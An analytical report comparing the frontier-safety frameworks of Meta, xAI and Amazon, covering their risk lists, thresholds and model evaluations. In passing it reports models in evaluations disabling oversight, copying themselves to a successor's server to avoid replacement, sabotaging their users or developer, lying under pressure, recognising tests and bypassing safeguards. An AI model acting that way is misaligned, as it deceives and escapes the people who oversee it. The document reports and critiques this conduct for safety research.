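Loss of control would have counted as a theoretical risk in 2025, and Meta still calls the threat modelling for it "nascent". Meta leaves physical autonomy off its list for much the same reason, but it found two parts of loss of control that it could measure. Meta therefore still chooses which risks to list by whether it can measure them, though it now speaks more favourably of those it can't.

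### What happens when a model crosses a threshold

As the list grew, Meta softened the consequences of reaching the upper levels.

| Risk level | Measure in 2025 | Measure in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Stop | Develop with mitigations |
| High | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations |
| Moderate or lower | Release | Deploy |

Little has changed at the high risk level except the label. As in 2025, Meta can release a model at this level if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate.

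The critical level has changed more, and Meta's commitment there is now weaker. In 2025 Meta committed to stop development and resume only if it found another barrier that would still prevent the catastrophe. Under version 2, Meta may continue once it has completed its risk assessments and validated safeguards that bring the risk down to moderate. Development would probably still pause, because Meta says it can't actively work on a model under the tight security this level requires. But the pause ends when Meta's Chief AI Officer and Director of Alignment and Risk are satisfied with the company's own safeguards.

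The change does not obviously break the promise Meta made in Seoul, where companies agreed to halt only if they could not keep risks below their thresholds. It may also follow from the broader standard. More models will "substantially contribute" to a scenario than would have uniquely enabled one, and a company that expects to reach a threshold more often has a stronger reason to avoid having to halt when it does. Meta mentions none of this in its 8 April announcement, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), which calls the new version "more rigorous" and says that it strengthens deployment decisions. That description fits the new reporting requirements and the wider list, but not the critical level.

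### How Meta applied the list to Muse Spark

Muse Spark was Meta's first frontier model without open weights, as The Decoder reported at its launch, when the full safety report had yet to appear. The report followed about three weeks later. Meta rated the model in each domain before and after adding safeguards:

| Domain | Before safeguards | After safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological | High | Moderate or lower |
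| Cybersecurity | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower |
| Loss of control | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower |

In chemistry and biology, Muse Spark did substantially better than human experts on some tests, including tests of laboratory troubleshooting. Meta could not rule out that the model would substantially contribute to a threat scenario without safeguards, which was enough for a high rating. It then trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and added monitoring for persistent misuse. With these safeguards, the system refused 98% of the requests in one biological test. Meta's framework gives 80% as an example of an acceptable minimum. Such safeguards work much better on a closed model, because anyone with the weights can try to train the refusals away. Meta did not test for this because it assumed users would not have the weights.

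The cybersecurity assessment had a numerical trigger, which Meta had avoided in 2025. A model that solves at least 75% of the simple hacking challenges in any category, given ten attempts at each, must then be tested on more realistic ones. Muse Spark solved 79% of one set of 40 challenges and 86% of a larger set. It then failed all ten of the realistic attacks that required moving through several machines, so Meta rated it moderate.

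The results for loss of control are harder to interpret. Muse Spark did poorly at work that could speed up AI research, winning a medal in about 16% of its attempts at machine-learning competitions, while Meta treats 60% as a warning sign. It was also bad at pursuing a hidden task while a monitor watched. However, when Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave it strong incentives to resist its developers in test scenarios, it tried to disable oversight at what Meta calls "significant rates". In another test, it acted harmfully under pressure in 47.7% of cases, while GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 never did. Meta's framework gives 50% as an example of the highest acceptable rate, which is very generous. The moderate rating therefore depends mostly on Muse Spark's limited capabilities, and it will be harder to defend for a more capable model with the same tendencies.

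Apollo also found that Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any model it had examined before. This matters for Loss of Control 1 because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than elsewhere. Meta investigated and found that this awareness affected behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities or the decision to launch. Meta acknowledged that a sufficiently sophisticated model could make its results look credible, and that behavioural tests alone cannot rule this out.

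When Apollo strongly prompted Muse Spark to achieve a goal and let it discover that a successor would replace it, the model often copied itself to the successor's server and took its place. This result did not count towards the rating. Meta classed it as an emerging outcome because the scenario was simple and artificial, with no realistic monitoring. That objection is reasonable, but the scenarios in which the model tried to disable oversight were artificial too, and Meta reported those under a listed outcome. The difference in treatment depends largely on which failures of control Meta had chosen to list.

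Meta has since applied the same three domains to later models. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026), which covers a version that reasons for longer, keeps all the ratings from April. Meta ruled out the scenarios about accelerating AI research and defeating monitors because users could reach the model only through a chat window. This is hard to reconcile with the framework, where Meta says loss of control may be about equally likely in any type of deployment, including use inside the company.

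In July, Meta could no longer rule out a high cybersecurity risk rating before safeguards. According to its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), the new model solved 92.9% of the same 40 hacking challenges on the first attempt, up from 65.4%. Loss of control risk stayed at moderate or lower, and the rate of harmful behaviour under pressure fell from 47.7% to 1.1%.

The July report still refers to version 2 of the framework, and Meta appears to have published no later one. On 12 October Meta released two more capable models, introduced in *Muse Wonder* (2026). *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the accompanying model card covers the same three domains, and that Meta again could not rule out that, without safeguards, the models would rate high for chemical and biological misuse. Meta has committed to updating the framework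 at least every twelve months, so the next version is due by April 2027.

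## xAI: malicious use paired with loss of control

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the developer of the Grok models, put loss of control on its list fourteen months before Meta did. Its first framework, a draft from February 2025, has only two categories of risk, malicious use and loss of control. xAI kept them through two more versions, then switched to four domains in June 2026.

| Version | Risks listed | Reason given for the choice | Numerical limits |
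|---|---|---|---|
| Draft *Risk Management Framework*, February 2025 | Malicious use; loss of control | None | Samples only |
| *Risk Management Framework*, 20 August 2025 | Malicious use; loss of control | They cover many scenarios; loss of control is prominent in public debate | Two |
| *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*, 30 December 2025 | Malicious use; loss of control | The same, plus California's definition of catastrophic risk | The same two |
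| *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*, 30 June 2026 | CBRN; offensive cybersecurity; loss of control; harmful manipulation | "Early analysis", with a footnote to the EU Code of Practice | None |

xAI wrote the draft for future models "not currently in development", so it covered nothing that people could already use. The company promised an update within three months and took about six. In the meantime it released Grok 4 without a safety report. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, contrasted this with Musk's long-standing warnings about the dangers of AI. The missing report and the finished framework both carry the date 20 August 2025.

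### A division by the source of the harm

xAI's two categories differ in where the harm comes from. Malicious use starts with a person who wants to hurt others and uses Grok to do it, whether with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or through a cyberattack. Loss of control starts with the model's own tendencies, such as a tendency to deceive, and needs no malicious user. Anthropic had identified much the same two sources of catastrophe in 2023.

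In xAI's scheme, hacking ability matters for both malicious use and loss of control. A criminal could use Grok to attack a power grid, and an AI system that had escaped its developers' control could use the same skill to copy itself between servers or prevent a shutdown. The scheme also allows for disasters without a malicious user, which Meta's 2025 method did not.

But a company that uses broad categories still has to decide what to test. Malicious use also includes fraud and propaganda, yet in its August framework xAI (2025) concentrates on weapons of mass destruction and attacks on critical infrastructure that could cause more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The malicious use category therefore still contains a list of weapons.

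xAI gives little reason for choosing these two categories. It says they cover many specific scenarios, which would be true of almost any two categories this broad. It introduces loss of control as one of the most salient risks "within the public consciousness", which is an odd basis for a safety policy, since the public could easily be worried about the wrong things. The better reason comes a few lines later, where xAI accepts that AI systems may develop values that conflict with humanity's interests and cause widespread harm.

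### Three kinds of behaviour

xAI does not try to test for each possible disaster. It measures behaviours that would make disasters more or less likely, and sorts them into three groups. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) gives results for each:

| Behaviour | What xAI wants to know | Results for Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Abuse potential | Whether the model helps people who ask for something harmful, or obeys instructions that an attacker has slipped in | Answered almost none of several thousand criminal requests; went along with 14% of harmful multi-step tasks; attackers hijacked it in 2% of attempts |
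| Concerning propensities | Whether the model tends to deceive, flatter or show political bias | Lied on 43% of questions in a test of honesty; sycophancy rate of 7% |
| Dual-use capabilities | What the model could do for an attacker if it had no safeguards | Beat human experts at troubleshooting virology experiments; solved 43% of a set of hacking challenges |

Of the three groups, abuse potential matters mostly for malicious use and propensities matter mostly for loss of control, while dual-use capabilities contribute to both. xAI gives the examples of a terrorist group that wants help making a chemical weapon, for which the model would need advanced scientific knowledge, and a rogue AI that smuggles out its own weights, for which it would need to manipulate people and hack computers.

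This approach lets xAI measure a tendency to deceive without knowing what disaster the deception might lead to, whereas Meta's 2025 tests required a scenario. The drawback is that it doesn't require xAI to explain how much a given tendency adds to the risk, and xAI offers no explanation.

### Nuclear weapons: on the list but not tested

Within malicious use, xAI prioritizes biological weapons, arguing that they could do the most harm and that the best models already make them significantly easier to create. The August framework identifies five steps towards a biological or chemical weapon at which Grok should not give substantial help, from planning an attack to carrying out the laboratory work. Filters screen conversations for these topics. xAI also says it will deploy a system only if the system answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry. The Grok 4 card does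 not report a result for this test, but it reports near-zero answer rates on a broader set of criminal requests.

xAI handles nuclear and radiological weapons very differently. They are on the list, but the company did not test Grok 4 for them at all. It reasoned that governments keep the sensitive information secret, so Grok is unlikely to have trained on it, and that strict controls on nuclear material would stop anyone from acting on what Grok did know. Meta gave a similar argument about materials in 2026, but used it to keep nuclear risk off its list. The two lists look different here, although neither company was measuring what its models knew about nuclear weapons. Like Meta's, xAI's argument is weaker for radiological weapons.

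For cyberattacks, xAI relied on Grok's ordinary training to refuse criminal requests. It cited outside testers who found that its models were still worse than a human professional at realistic attacks that chain many exploits.

The draft had been stricter on paper. xAI suggested sample limits there for six tests of biology and hacking, and Grok 4 went on to exceed all five of those for which its card gives a score:

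| Test | Sample limit in the draft | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 15% | 60% (text-only questions) |
| WMDP-Bio, on hazardous biological knowledge | 65% | 87% |
| BioLP-bench, on finding errors in laboratory protocols | 20% | 47% |
| Cybench, on hacking | 30% | 43% |
| WMDP-Cyber, on hazardous knowledge of hacking | 50% | 79% |

xAI dropped these limits from the finished framework. The comparison is not quite fair, because the draft seems to apply the limits to a model with its safeguards in place, and xAI removed the safeguards to get Grok 4's scores. There is also a case for dropping the biology limits, since by August xAI had accepted that Grok 4 was highly capable in biology and was relying on filters instead. It is harder to defend dropping the hacking limits, because there xAI still argued that the model wasn't capable enough to need special protection.

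### Turning loss of control into a number

The draft names four properties that could make an AI system harder to control: deception, power-seeking, "fitness maximization" (favouring the spread of systems like itself) and incorrigibility (protecting its values from being changed). xAI proposed a sample limit for each. Three of the limits would have applied to results from tests of the model's preferences. For example, the limit for coercive power was a correlation below zero, which means the model would have to rate outcomes lower the more coercive power they gave it.

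By August xAI had removed the tests of preferences without saying why. It added a test of sycophancy but set no limit for it. Deception was the only property that still had a limit. xAI measured it with MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge), a set of 1,000 questions that Meta's 2026 framework also uses.

MASK tests whether a model states what it believes when under pressure to say otherwise. The tester first asks the model a question in a situation where lying would be useful. In one example, the model's instructions make it a zoo's marketing assistant, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The tester then asks about the same fact in a neutral setting to find out what the model believes, and compares the two answers. The answer given under pressure counts as a lie if it explicitly contradicts a belief the model otherwise holds consistently.

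xAI's limit is a dishonesty rate of "less than 1 out of 2 on MASK", and it presents this as its criterion for accepting the risk of deploying a system. It does not explain the number. The draft had already used 50% as its sample figure, so xAI probably did not choose it to suit Grok 4, which scored 43%. But a model can pass while telling the truth much less than half the time, because refusals and evasive answers do not count as lies.

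### The release of Grok Code Fast 1

Six days after the date on the framework, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9%, above the limit, for a small, fast coding model. xAI released the model anyway. It noted that the rate was higher than Grok 4's but did not mention that it was over the limit.

The company suggested that its safety training was partly to blame, because it teaches the model to answer every question unless the question shows clear intent to do something on a list of prohibited activities. xAI also said that the model was weaker than Grok 4 in every dangerous capability it measured, so the overall risk of malicious use and loss of control was low. Because xAI had built the model for coding and did not expect wide use as a general assistant, it said the MASK result did "not currently pose serious concerns".

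The first reason has some merit, because a model that can't do much damage is less dangerous whatever its tendencies. This one solved 22.5% of the hacking challenges, about half of Grok 4's rate. But the limit in the framework has no exception for weaker models. xAI could have cited a different passage, which says that the benefits of a release may sometimes outweigh the risks that one benchmark identifies, but it did not.

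The second reason is much weaker. Earlier in the same card, xAI says that people can use the model for general chat, and gives this as its reason for running most of the Grok 4 tests on it. It also isn't obvious that honesty matters less in coding. Coding is surely at least as relevant to loss of control as any other ordinary use of Grok, since a coding agent edits files and runs commands with little supervision, and its user often depends on the agent's account of what it has done.

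Later models came close to the limit, and one exceeded it when answering without reasoning. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) describes a model that can skip reasoning to answer faster. According to Microsoft's catalogue page, *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, the model lied on 47% of the questions with reasoning and 63% without it. For Grok 4.1, released in November 2025, The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy* reports rates of 49% with reasoning and 46% without it. Both rates were higher than Grok 4's, although xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) says the company trained the model to be honest and that such training reduces deception.

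| Model | Date | Dishonesty rate | Below xAI's limit of 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | August 2025 | 43% | Yes |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 2025 | 71.9% | No |
| Grok 4 Fast | September 2025 | 47% with reasoning, 63% without | Only with reasoning |
| Grok 4.1 | November 2025 | 49% with reasoning, 46% without | Yes |
| Grok 4.20 | April 2026 | 27%, on a modified version | Yes |
| Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | 0.67%, on MASK-Rectified | No limit in force |
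| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | 1.90%, on MASK-Rectified | No limit in force |

### Whether honesty on MASK says anything about control

Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety practices, argued soon after the August framework appeared that MASK has almost nothing to do with the risk of losing control. His main objection is that a model with harmful goals of its own would have good reason to behave well in tests so that its developer would deploy it. A low MASK score therefore can't distinguish such a model from a safe one.

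He also thinks MASK measures the wrong kind of lie. In the zoo example, the model answers falsely because its instructions push it towards a false answer and it puts being helpful ahead of being honest, not because it has a secret aim. A model could do this constantly without being inclined to escape its developers, or never do it and still be dangerous. Even if MASK were relevant, he argues, a limit of 50% would be far too high, and training a model to score well on it would make the score less informative. He considers the draft's tests of preferences no better and does not want xAI to return to them. He prefers methods that could still protect people if a model turned out to be misaligned, such as monitoring and restricting what it can do, along with broader audits of its behaviour.

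These objections are mostly right, though dishonesty is relevant to control. People who supervise an AI system rely partly on what it tells them, and a model that readily says false things under mild pressure is harder to supervise. A bad score on MASK is therefore a reasonable warning sign, but it is a mistake to treat a good score, or in this case a mediocre one, as enough to accept the risk.

xAI does not answer Stein-Perlman directly in any of its documents, but several contain partial replies. In the August framework, xAI concedes that a model may behave differently if it recognises a test, and says that realistic evaluations are hard to build. It also planned to add limits for other benchmarks. xAI (2025) repeated that plan in the December version and left the MASK limit unchanged. The main addition was California's definition of catastrophic risk. This replaced xAI's figure of 100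 deaths with death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and it covers models that evade their developer's control.

The fullest reply came in April 2026, when xAI ran the kind of audit that Stein-Perlman had recommended. For the *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), an automated auditor turned scenarios written by hand into detailed simulated tasks and pressured the model to misbehave. In the sabotage tests, Grok 4.20 acted against its user in 14% of cases and against xAI in 4%, down from 23% and 12% for Grok 4. It did so when it had wide powers and evidence of serious wrongdoing by the people it worked for, such as a plan to flood a village. Operators don't fully control a model that overrides them whenever it judges them to be wicked, even if many people would approve of sabotage in that case.

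xAI acknowledges that the audit has limits. In 9% of cases, Grok 4.20's output mentioned that the model might be in a test, and it may have detected other tests without mentioning them. xAI also set no maximum acceptable level of sabotage, so the audit could not have blocked the release under the framework, though it gives a much better picture of the risk than MASK does.

In the summer of 2026 xAI also changed how it scores MASK. Its new version, MASK-Rectified, no longer counts an answer as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. This accepts part of the criticism, since an assistant told to promote a zoo may be playing a role. The rate of lies fell from 27% for Grok 4.20 under the old method to 0.67% for Grok 4.5 under the new one. xAI has not published a score for either model under the other method, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the fall reflects a more honest model.

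### Four domains in June 2026

xAI (2026) replaced the two categories with four domains in the version that took effect on 30 June: CBRN weapons, offensive cybersecurity, loss of control and harmful manipulation. These are the four risks that the EU Code of Practice requires its signatories to assess. xAI says that "early analysis" identified them as the areas where severe outcomes are most likely, much as Google had cited preliminary research in 2024. A footnote to the word "analysis" points to the EU Code. xAI describes no analysis of its own that would have led to these four and not others.

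Among the new domains, CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control each have a section that explains the risk and what xAI does about it. The framework only defines harmful manipulation, as the misuse of highly manipulative models in ways that could reasonably result in large-scale harm, and names no test or safeguard for it. The later part on safeguards still uses the old division into malicious use and loss of control.

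xAI had in fact been testing for manipulation since Grok 4. It uses a game in which the model has 15 turns to get another AI model to say a secret codeword, without saying the word itself or letting the other model guess it. Grok 4.20 won 8% of its games, and xAI concluded that it posed no significant risk of advanced persuasion, since it did badly even at a simple test. That is a reasonable inference from a low score. But the company's stated concern is large-scale disinformation, and tricking a small version of Grok 3 into saying a word is a very long way from changing what millions of people believe. A high score would have been just as hard to interpret.

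Cybersecurity gained the most prominence. In 2025 xAI played down the risk because its models were worse than professionals at cybersecurity. It now says the best models, when set up as agents, can already give attackers meaningful uplift, and it calls AI-accelerated cyberattacks a "core risk domain".

The new version defines loss of control more clearly than the earlier ones, but xAI still describes the scenarios as "speculative and difficult to precisely specify", a phrase it has used since August 2025. In the same document, xAI says it works to identify and mitigate the most likely scenarios, but it doesn't name any. Meta, by contrast, named two specific failures that it could test for. xAI's framework no longer mentions the possibility that a model might develop values that conflict with humanity's. xAI also replaced a 2025 example in which better hacking skills raised the risk of a "rogue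 AI" with one about people who use a model to attack others.

The new framework also drops MASK and every other numerical limit. xAI says it will use "a set of benchmarks" for loss of control and will proceed with a model only if its risks are acceptable. That is firmer than the 2025 wording, which allowed expected benefits to outweigh a bad result. xAI also refers to thresholds and risk tiers but does not define them, although the companies promised in Seoul to set out thresholds for intolerable risk. The old limit on MASK was a poor one, but it was specific enough for outsiders to notice when xAI broke it, and the new version has no limit they could check in the same way.

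### Grok under SpaceX

SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in February 2026, as Gizmodo's *MechaHitler Is SpaceX’s Problem Now* reported. The June framework still carries xAI's name, but the *Grok 4.5 Model Card* and later documents use SpaceXAI, a trading name of the same legal entity. The company does not appear to have published a newer framework.

But it has changed how it reports on its models. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), from August, has no section on loss of control or harmful manipulation and no audit like the one in April. MASK-Rectified and a sycophancy test appear near the end under "Behaviors", where the company describes them as relevant to reliability, neutrality and controllability. The card now includes a test for nuclear and radiological risk, which measures whether Grok refuses dangerous requests rather than its knowledge of the subject.

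The card also says that Grok 4.6 scores below the framework's "safety thresholds" for dangerous knowledge of biology and chemistry. Readers cannot check this because the June framework gives no such thresholds. The only limits xAI has published are the sample limits in its 2025 draft, which were 15% for the virology test and 65% for WMDP-Bio. Tested without its safeguards, Grok 4.6 scored 67.4% on the virology test and 90.0% on WMDP-Bio.

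Google and OpenAI assess automated AI research as a risk, and Meta covers it under loss of control, with a scenario about accelerating AI development. xAI has not made it a risk domain in any version of its framework, which has no equivalent of Meta's scenario. The Grok 4.6 card instead presents the ability as a selling point. SpaceXAI measures how well Grok can help build its successors because it expects progress there to improve the model's other abilities. In one trial, an early version of Grok 4.6 spent five hours speeding up the software that runs it. It worked through 297 possible improvements and proposed seven changes, three of which are now in use for live users. The gains were small, between 1.5% and 3.1%.

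Grok 4.7 followed on 21 September. It has a larger underlying model, which the company trained mainly on harder tasks, many of which take hours to complete. The safety passage in SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) covers refusals, resistance to jailbreaks, cybersecurity and biology, but doesn't mention loss of control or manipulation.

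## Amazon: three domains and little stated reasoning

Amazon published its *Frontier Model Safety Framework* in February 2025, in time for the Paris summit. It covers CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, and automated AI research and development. Neither Meta nor xAI made the last of these a domain that month. The framework applies only to models that Amazon develops, not to other companies' models that it hosts. Amazon describes all three domains on a single page and gives much more space to its security practices.

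Each domain has one threshold:

| Domain | A model reaches the threshold if it could |
|---|---|
| CBRN weapons proliferation | Instruct a non-expert, interactively and at an expert's level, so that this person could reliably make and use a CBRN weapon |
| Offensive cyber operations | Enable a moderately skilled person, such as someone with an undergraduate's understanding of hacking, to find valuable new vulnerabilities and automate attacks on them |
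| Automated AI research and development | Take the place of human researchers and handle every stage, from first experiments to release, of making frontier models that pose severe risks |

For weapons and cyberattacks, a model reaches Amazon's threshold only if it gives material uplift beyond publicly available research and tools. Amazon sets no numerical limits. It first runs a "maximal capability evaluation" to measure the most a model can do. If the model reaches a threshold, Amazon adds safeguards, tests them, and does not deploy the model until they are adequate. Senior leaders review the results before the final decision.

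### The implied selection rule

Amazon comes closest to stating a selection rule in one sentence of its framework's introduction. It says the framework focuses on severe risks that are "unique to frontier AI models" as they grow, and that need specialised tests and safeguards. Amazon later describes its thresholds as capabilities that could cause the public significant harm "if misused". So a risk presumably qualifies if it is severe, specific to frontier models, the result of misuse, and hard to assess with ordinary methods. Amazon handles all other risks through its broader work on responsible AI, which has eight dimensions.

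Amazon's list is hard to derive from this rule. By "unique", Amazon probably means that the extra help from a model is unique, since a literal reading would exclude both weapons and cyberattacks. People made nerve gas and broke into computers long before language models existed. But mass persuasion could then qualify too, because a model can give a propagandist help that was not available before. Loss of control is the risk most clearly unique to advanced AI, because it cannot happen without an AI system. Only the condition about misuse excludes it, and Amazon does not defend that condition.

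Amazon also never explains why its domains are more urgent than the alternatives. It briefly describes what a model might do in each, which shows only why the domain is dangerous. It does not discuss persuasion, loss of control or any other risk it left out. Readers can apply Meta's four tests to an omitted risk and guess which one it failed, but Amazon's rule is too loose for that.

In October 2025, Amazon answered a questionnaire for the G7's Hiroshima Process. The opening question is how a company defines and classifies AI risks. In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), Amazon says it uses the thresholds in its framework and refers readers to that part of the framework. This doesn't help much, because the thresholds are the classification that needs explaining.

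### Automated AI research as a route to other harms

Amazon explains why it included AI research more fully than it explains anything else on the list, though in only two sentences. It says that automating the work could speed up progress on global problems, but could also speed up the development of models that pose "enhanced CBRN, Offensive Cybersecurity, or other severe risks". The danger is therefore indirect, since someone may use a model that automates research to build another model that helps people make weapons or attack computers. Google had given much the same reason in 2024.

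Amazon therefore does not treat a model acting against its developers as a risk in itself. Suppose a model took over Amazon's research and secretly built flaws into its successors. Under the framework, this would matter only if the successors posed severe risks, and Amazon's two examples of such risks are CBRN weapons and hacking methods. The phrase "other severe risks" could be stretched to cover a successor that nobody can control, but Amazon does not mention that possibility.

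The threshold is also so high that a model doing nine-tenths of the researchers' work would not reach it, even if it made progress several times faster. When a model does reach it, Amazon commits only to withholding deployment until safeguards are in place. That is an odd remedy for this risk, because a model that automates AI research could do a great deal inside the company before any customer used it. In Seoul, Amazon had promised that in extreme cases it would not develop such a model at all.

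In *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*, Amazon researchers Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025) later gave a broader reason for the domain. They warn that fast research cycles with little human oversight could, if misaligned, allow "covert sabotage", and say Amazon included the domain because of these hazards. The framework does not mention sabotage, so either Amazon had a reason it did not publish, or its researchers supplied a better one afterwards.

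### What Amazon took from others

Amazon thanks METR for feedback on the framework. It cites the Frontier Model Forum's brief on safety evaluations twice, once to define an uplift study and once on testing safeguards. Both citations concern how to test a model, and Amazon cites nothing to support its choice of risks.

Amazon's framework looks much like Google's 2024 framework in structure. Its "Critical Capability Thresholds" are close in name and function to Google's "Critical Capability Levels", and both frameworks treat AI research as a separate domain, which only Google had done before Seoul. Amazon covers all CBRN weapons where Google covered only biosecurity, and it has no autonomy domain. Amazon does not cite Google, and some of the similarity may have come through METR, so the resemblance suggests but does not establish that Amazon borrowed from Google.

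### How Amazon tested for the three domains

Amazon has published evaluations of two models under the framework. Nova Premier was its most capable model in July 2025. Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework*, covered a newer reasoning model the following January. Amazon concluded that both were below the threshold in every domain. The table compares them with Nova Pro, an earlier model:

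| Test | Nova Pro | Nova Premier | Nova 2.0 Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, on hazardous biological knowledge | 82% | 84% | 82% |
| WMDP-Chem, on hazardous chemical knowledge | 63% | 66% | 71% |
| ProtocolQA, on correcting faulty laboratory procedures | 34% | 48% | 49% |
| BioLP-bench, on finding errors in laboratory protocols | 11% | 23% | 24% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 15% | 30% | 29% |
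| Cybench, on hacking, without guidance | 2.5% | 2.5% | 10% |
| Cybench, with guidance | 7.5% | 7.5% | 15% |

Expert virologists average about 22% on the virology test, even with internet access. Amazon's models therefore already outscored them on practical laboratory problems while remaining below the threshold, which suggests that the threshold depends heavily on "reliably" making and using a weapon.

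**CBRN weapons.** For Nova Premier, Amazon hired Nemesys Insights, an outside firm, to ask the model 120 biology questions. Three experts scored each answer. The model refused 17% of the questions and partly deflected another 18%. It answered the remaining 78 directly, including 44 that the experts thought it definitely should not have answered. These direct answers scored 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness. Nemesys concluded that the model routinely showed an ability that was "necessary but not sufficient" to cross the threshold for biological threats. Krishna and colleagues summarise the outside reviews as agreeing that the model is safe to release, which is an optimistic reading of Nemesys's conclusion.

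The exercise also did not meet Amazon's definition of an uplift study, because it did not compare people who had the model with people who had only other tools. For Nova 2.0 Lite, Nemesys ran a much larger uplift study with nearly 800 participants. It found that the model was below the threshold overall but gave meaningful help with the scientific and technical parts of planning a radiological attack. Amazon responded by strengthening its filters and monitoring for the relevant topics. The January evaluation does not report the size of the effect or how much larger it would have to be to cross the threshold.

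This is probably the most useful result in either evaluation. Meta leaves radiological weapons out of its ratings, and xAI did not test Grok 4 for them. Both companies reasoned in part that attackers would struggle to get the materials. The study shows that even a modest model can help with the planning. It does not refute the companies' argument, since a better plan is of little use to someone with no radioactive source. Amazon found the planning help, and could act on it, because it listed all four kinds of CBRN weapon and tested for each.

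**Cyberattacks.** Both models did much better on tests of security knowledge than on practical hacking tasks. Nova 2.0 Lite scored above 85% on two tests of general security knowledge, but solved only 4 of the 40 Cybench challenges (10%) without guidance. Grok 4 had solved 43% of a similar set the previous summer.

Amazon's security staff also tried to use Nova Premier to write malware that would escape detection and to find since-fixed flaws in older versions of open-source software. For Nova 2.0 Lite, the testers used practice networks from Hack The Box, a training platform. They let the model work alone, gave it extra context where it failed, and then had a person work alongside it. They saw a marginal improvement in cloud security, and concluded that the model would not enable a moderately skilled attacker to find and exploit valuable new flaws.

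Amazon's method for reaching its conclusion about Nova Premier was flawed. In one challenge, the model worked out how to build a malicious file, but a content filter stopped it before it wrote the final version. Krishna and colleagues treat this as reassuring, and suggest that several other failures also reflect the model's safety training more than a lack of technical knowledge. But a maximal capability evaluation should find the most a model can do, and a filter that interrupts the test hides this. The staff's malware tests had the same weakness, because their main finding was that the guardrails worked. Amazon was probably right that the model was not dangerous, given its low scores, but the same method could badly underestimate a stronger model.

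**AI research.** Amazon measured its models' AI research ability mainly with RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning tasks that a model works on alone with limited computing power. In one task, the model has to repair a language model's deliberately damaged embedding layer, the part that turns words into numbers. Nova Premier worked out much of the damaged model's structure from error messages but submitted a version that crashed. Nova 2.0 Lite copied over weights from a smaller working model without checking that they were the right size, and also failed. In another task, it had to design and train a model using only a few permitted operations. It tried one design after another and overlooked the training.

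Amazon describes these attempts in some detail but gives no overall RE-Bench score for either model, so it is hard to tell how far below the threshold the models were. METR reviewed Nova Premier's work on six tasks and found that every solution either did not run or did materially worse than the reference solution. It concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold and that more runs would almost certainly confirm this.

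METR came to the same conclusion about Nova 2.0 Lite, mostly from transcripts and benchmark scores that Amazon supplied. Amazon also gave METR enough information to set an upper limit on how long the company had used the model internally before release. The framework does not require this disclosure, but it is relevant because internal use matters most in the research domain.

For Nova Premier, Amazon added a test that concerned control more than research. An AI system generated 100 scenarios in which several copies of the model had to collaborate or compete on a complex project, with access to realistic tools. Other models checked whether the copies had used tools unsafely, bypassed safeguards or ignored the rules. They flagged 32.2% of the copies for review, compared with 17.4% for Nova Pro. Krishna and colleagues attribute the increase to the newer model's more complex behaviour and report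 that none of it crossed a critical threshold.

The result probably could not have affected the release, because the threshold is about replacing human researchers, and a model that breaks rules but is bad at research will never reach it. METR found no early signs of sabotage or deception in the scenarios it reviewed, but noted that Amazon's filters had been running and recommended repeating some of the tests without them. The Nova 2.0 Lite evaluation mentions multi-agent stress tests in its introduction but gives no results from any, so Amazon's researchers have measured something close to loss of control only once.

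### No sign of a revised list

Amazon promised to revisit the framework at least once a year and update it as necessary. It does not appear to have published a new version. The January 2026 evaluation used the 2025 text, which was still online that April. Amazon may have reviewed the framework and decided to change nothing, which would keep the promise.

Amazon's published list has therefore not changed under either the EU Code of Practice or California's SB 53, whereas xAI rewrote its framework to reflect both. Amazon may assess loss of control and harmful manipulation elsewhere, but its framework has no threshold for either.

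One likely reason for the lack of urgency is that Amazon's models were not very strong, and a company whose models are nowhere near its thresholds has little reason to work on those thresholds. In June 2026 Amazon's AI chief, Peter DeSantis, said that its models "haven't been at the frontier" (Stan, 2026, *Amazon AI chief admits models lag OpenAI and Anthropic*). *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the next month Amazon was retiring most of the Nova models, including Premier, to concentrate on a single frontier model.

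That excuse is getting weaker now that Amazon (2026) has introduced Ergo, a model for coding and other long tasks, on 1 December. Ergo scored 74.2% on the coding benchmark DeepSWE, slightly ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, but was well behind both on several other tests. On the machine-learning benchmark FrontierML, it scored 24.5%, compared with 6.4% for OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 and 57.5% for Opus 5.5. The Nova results provide very little evidence about a model like Ergo.

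Amazon also released Ergo with open weights, which weakens some of the safeguards in its framework. Amazon responded to the radiological finding with better filters and monitoring, but anyone who runs Ergo on their own hardware can do so without them. Many of the framework's security measures are meant to keep outsiders from getting the weights, which are already public. The framework also lists some protections built into the model, such as removing unsafe material from its training data and training it to resist malicious fine-tuning. The safety of an open model would depend heavily on how well these work.

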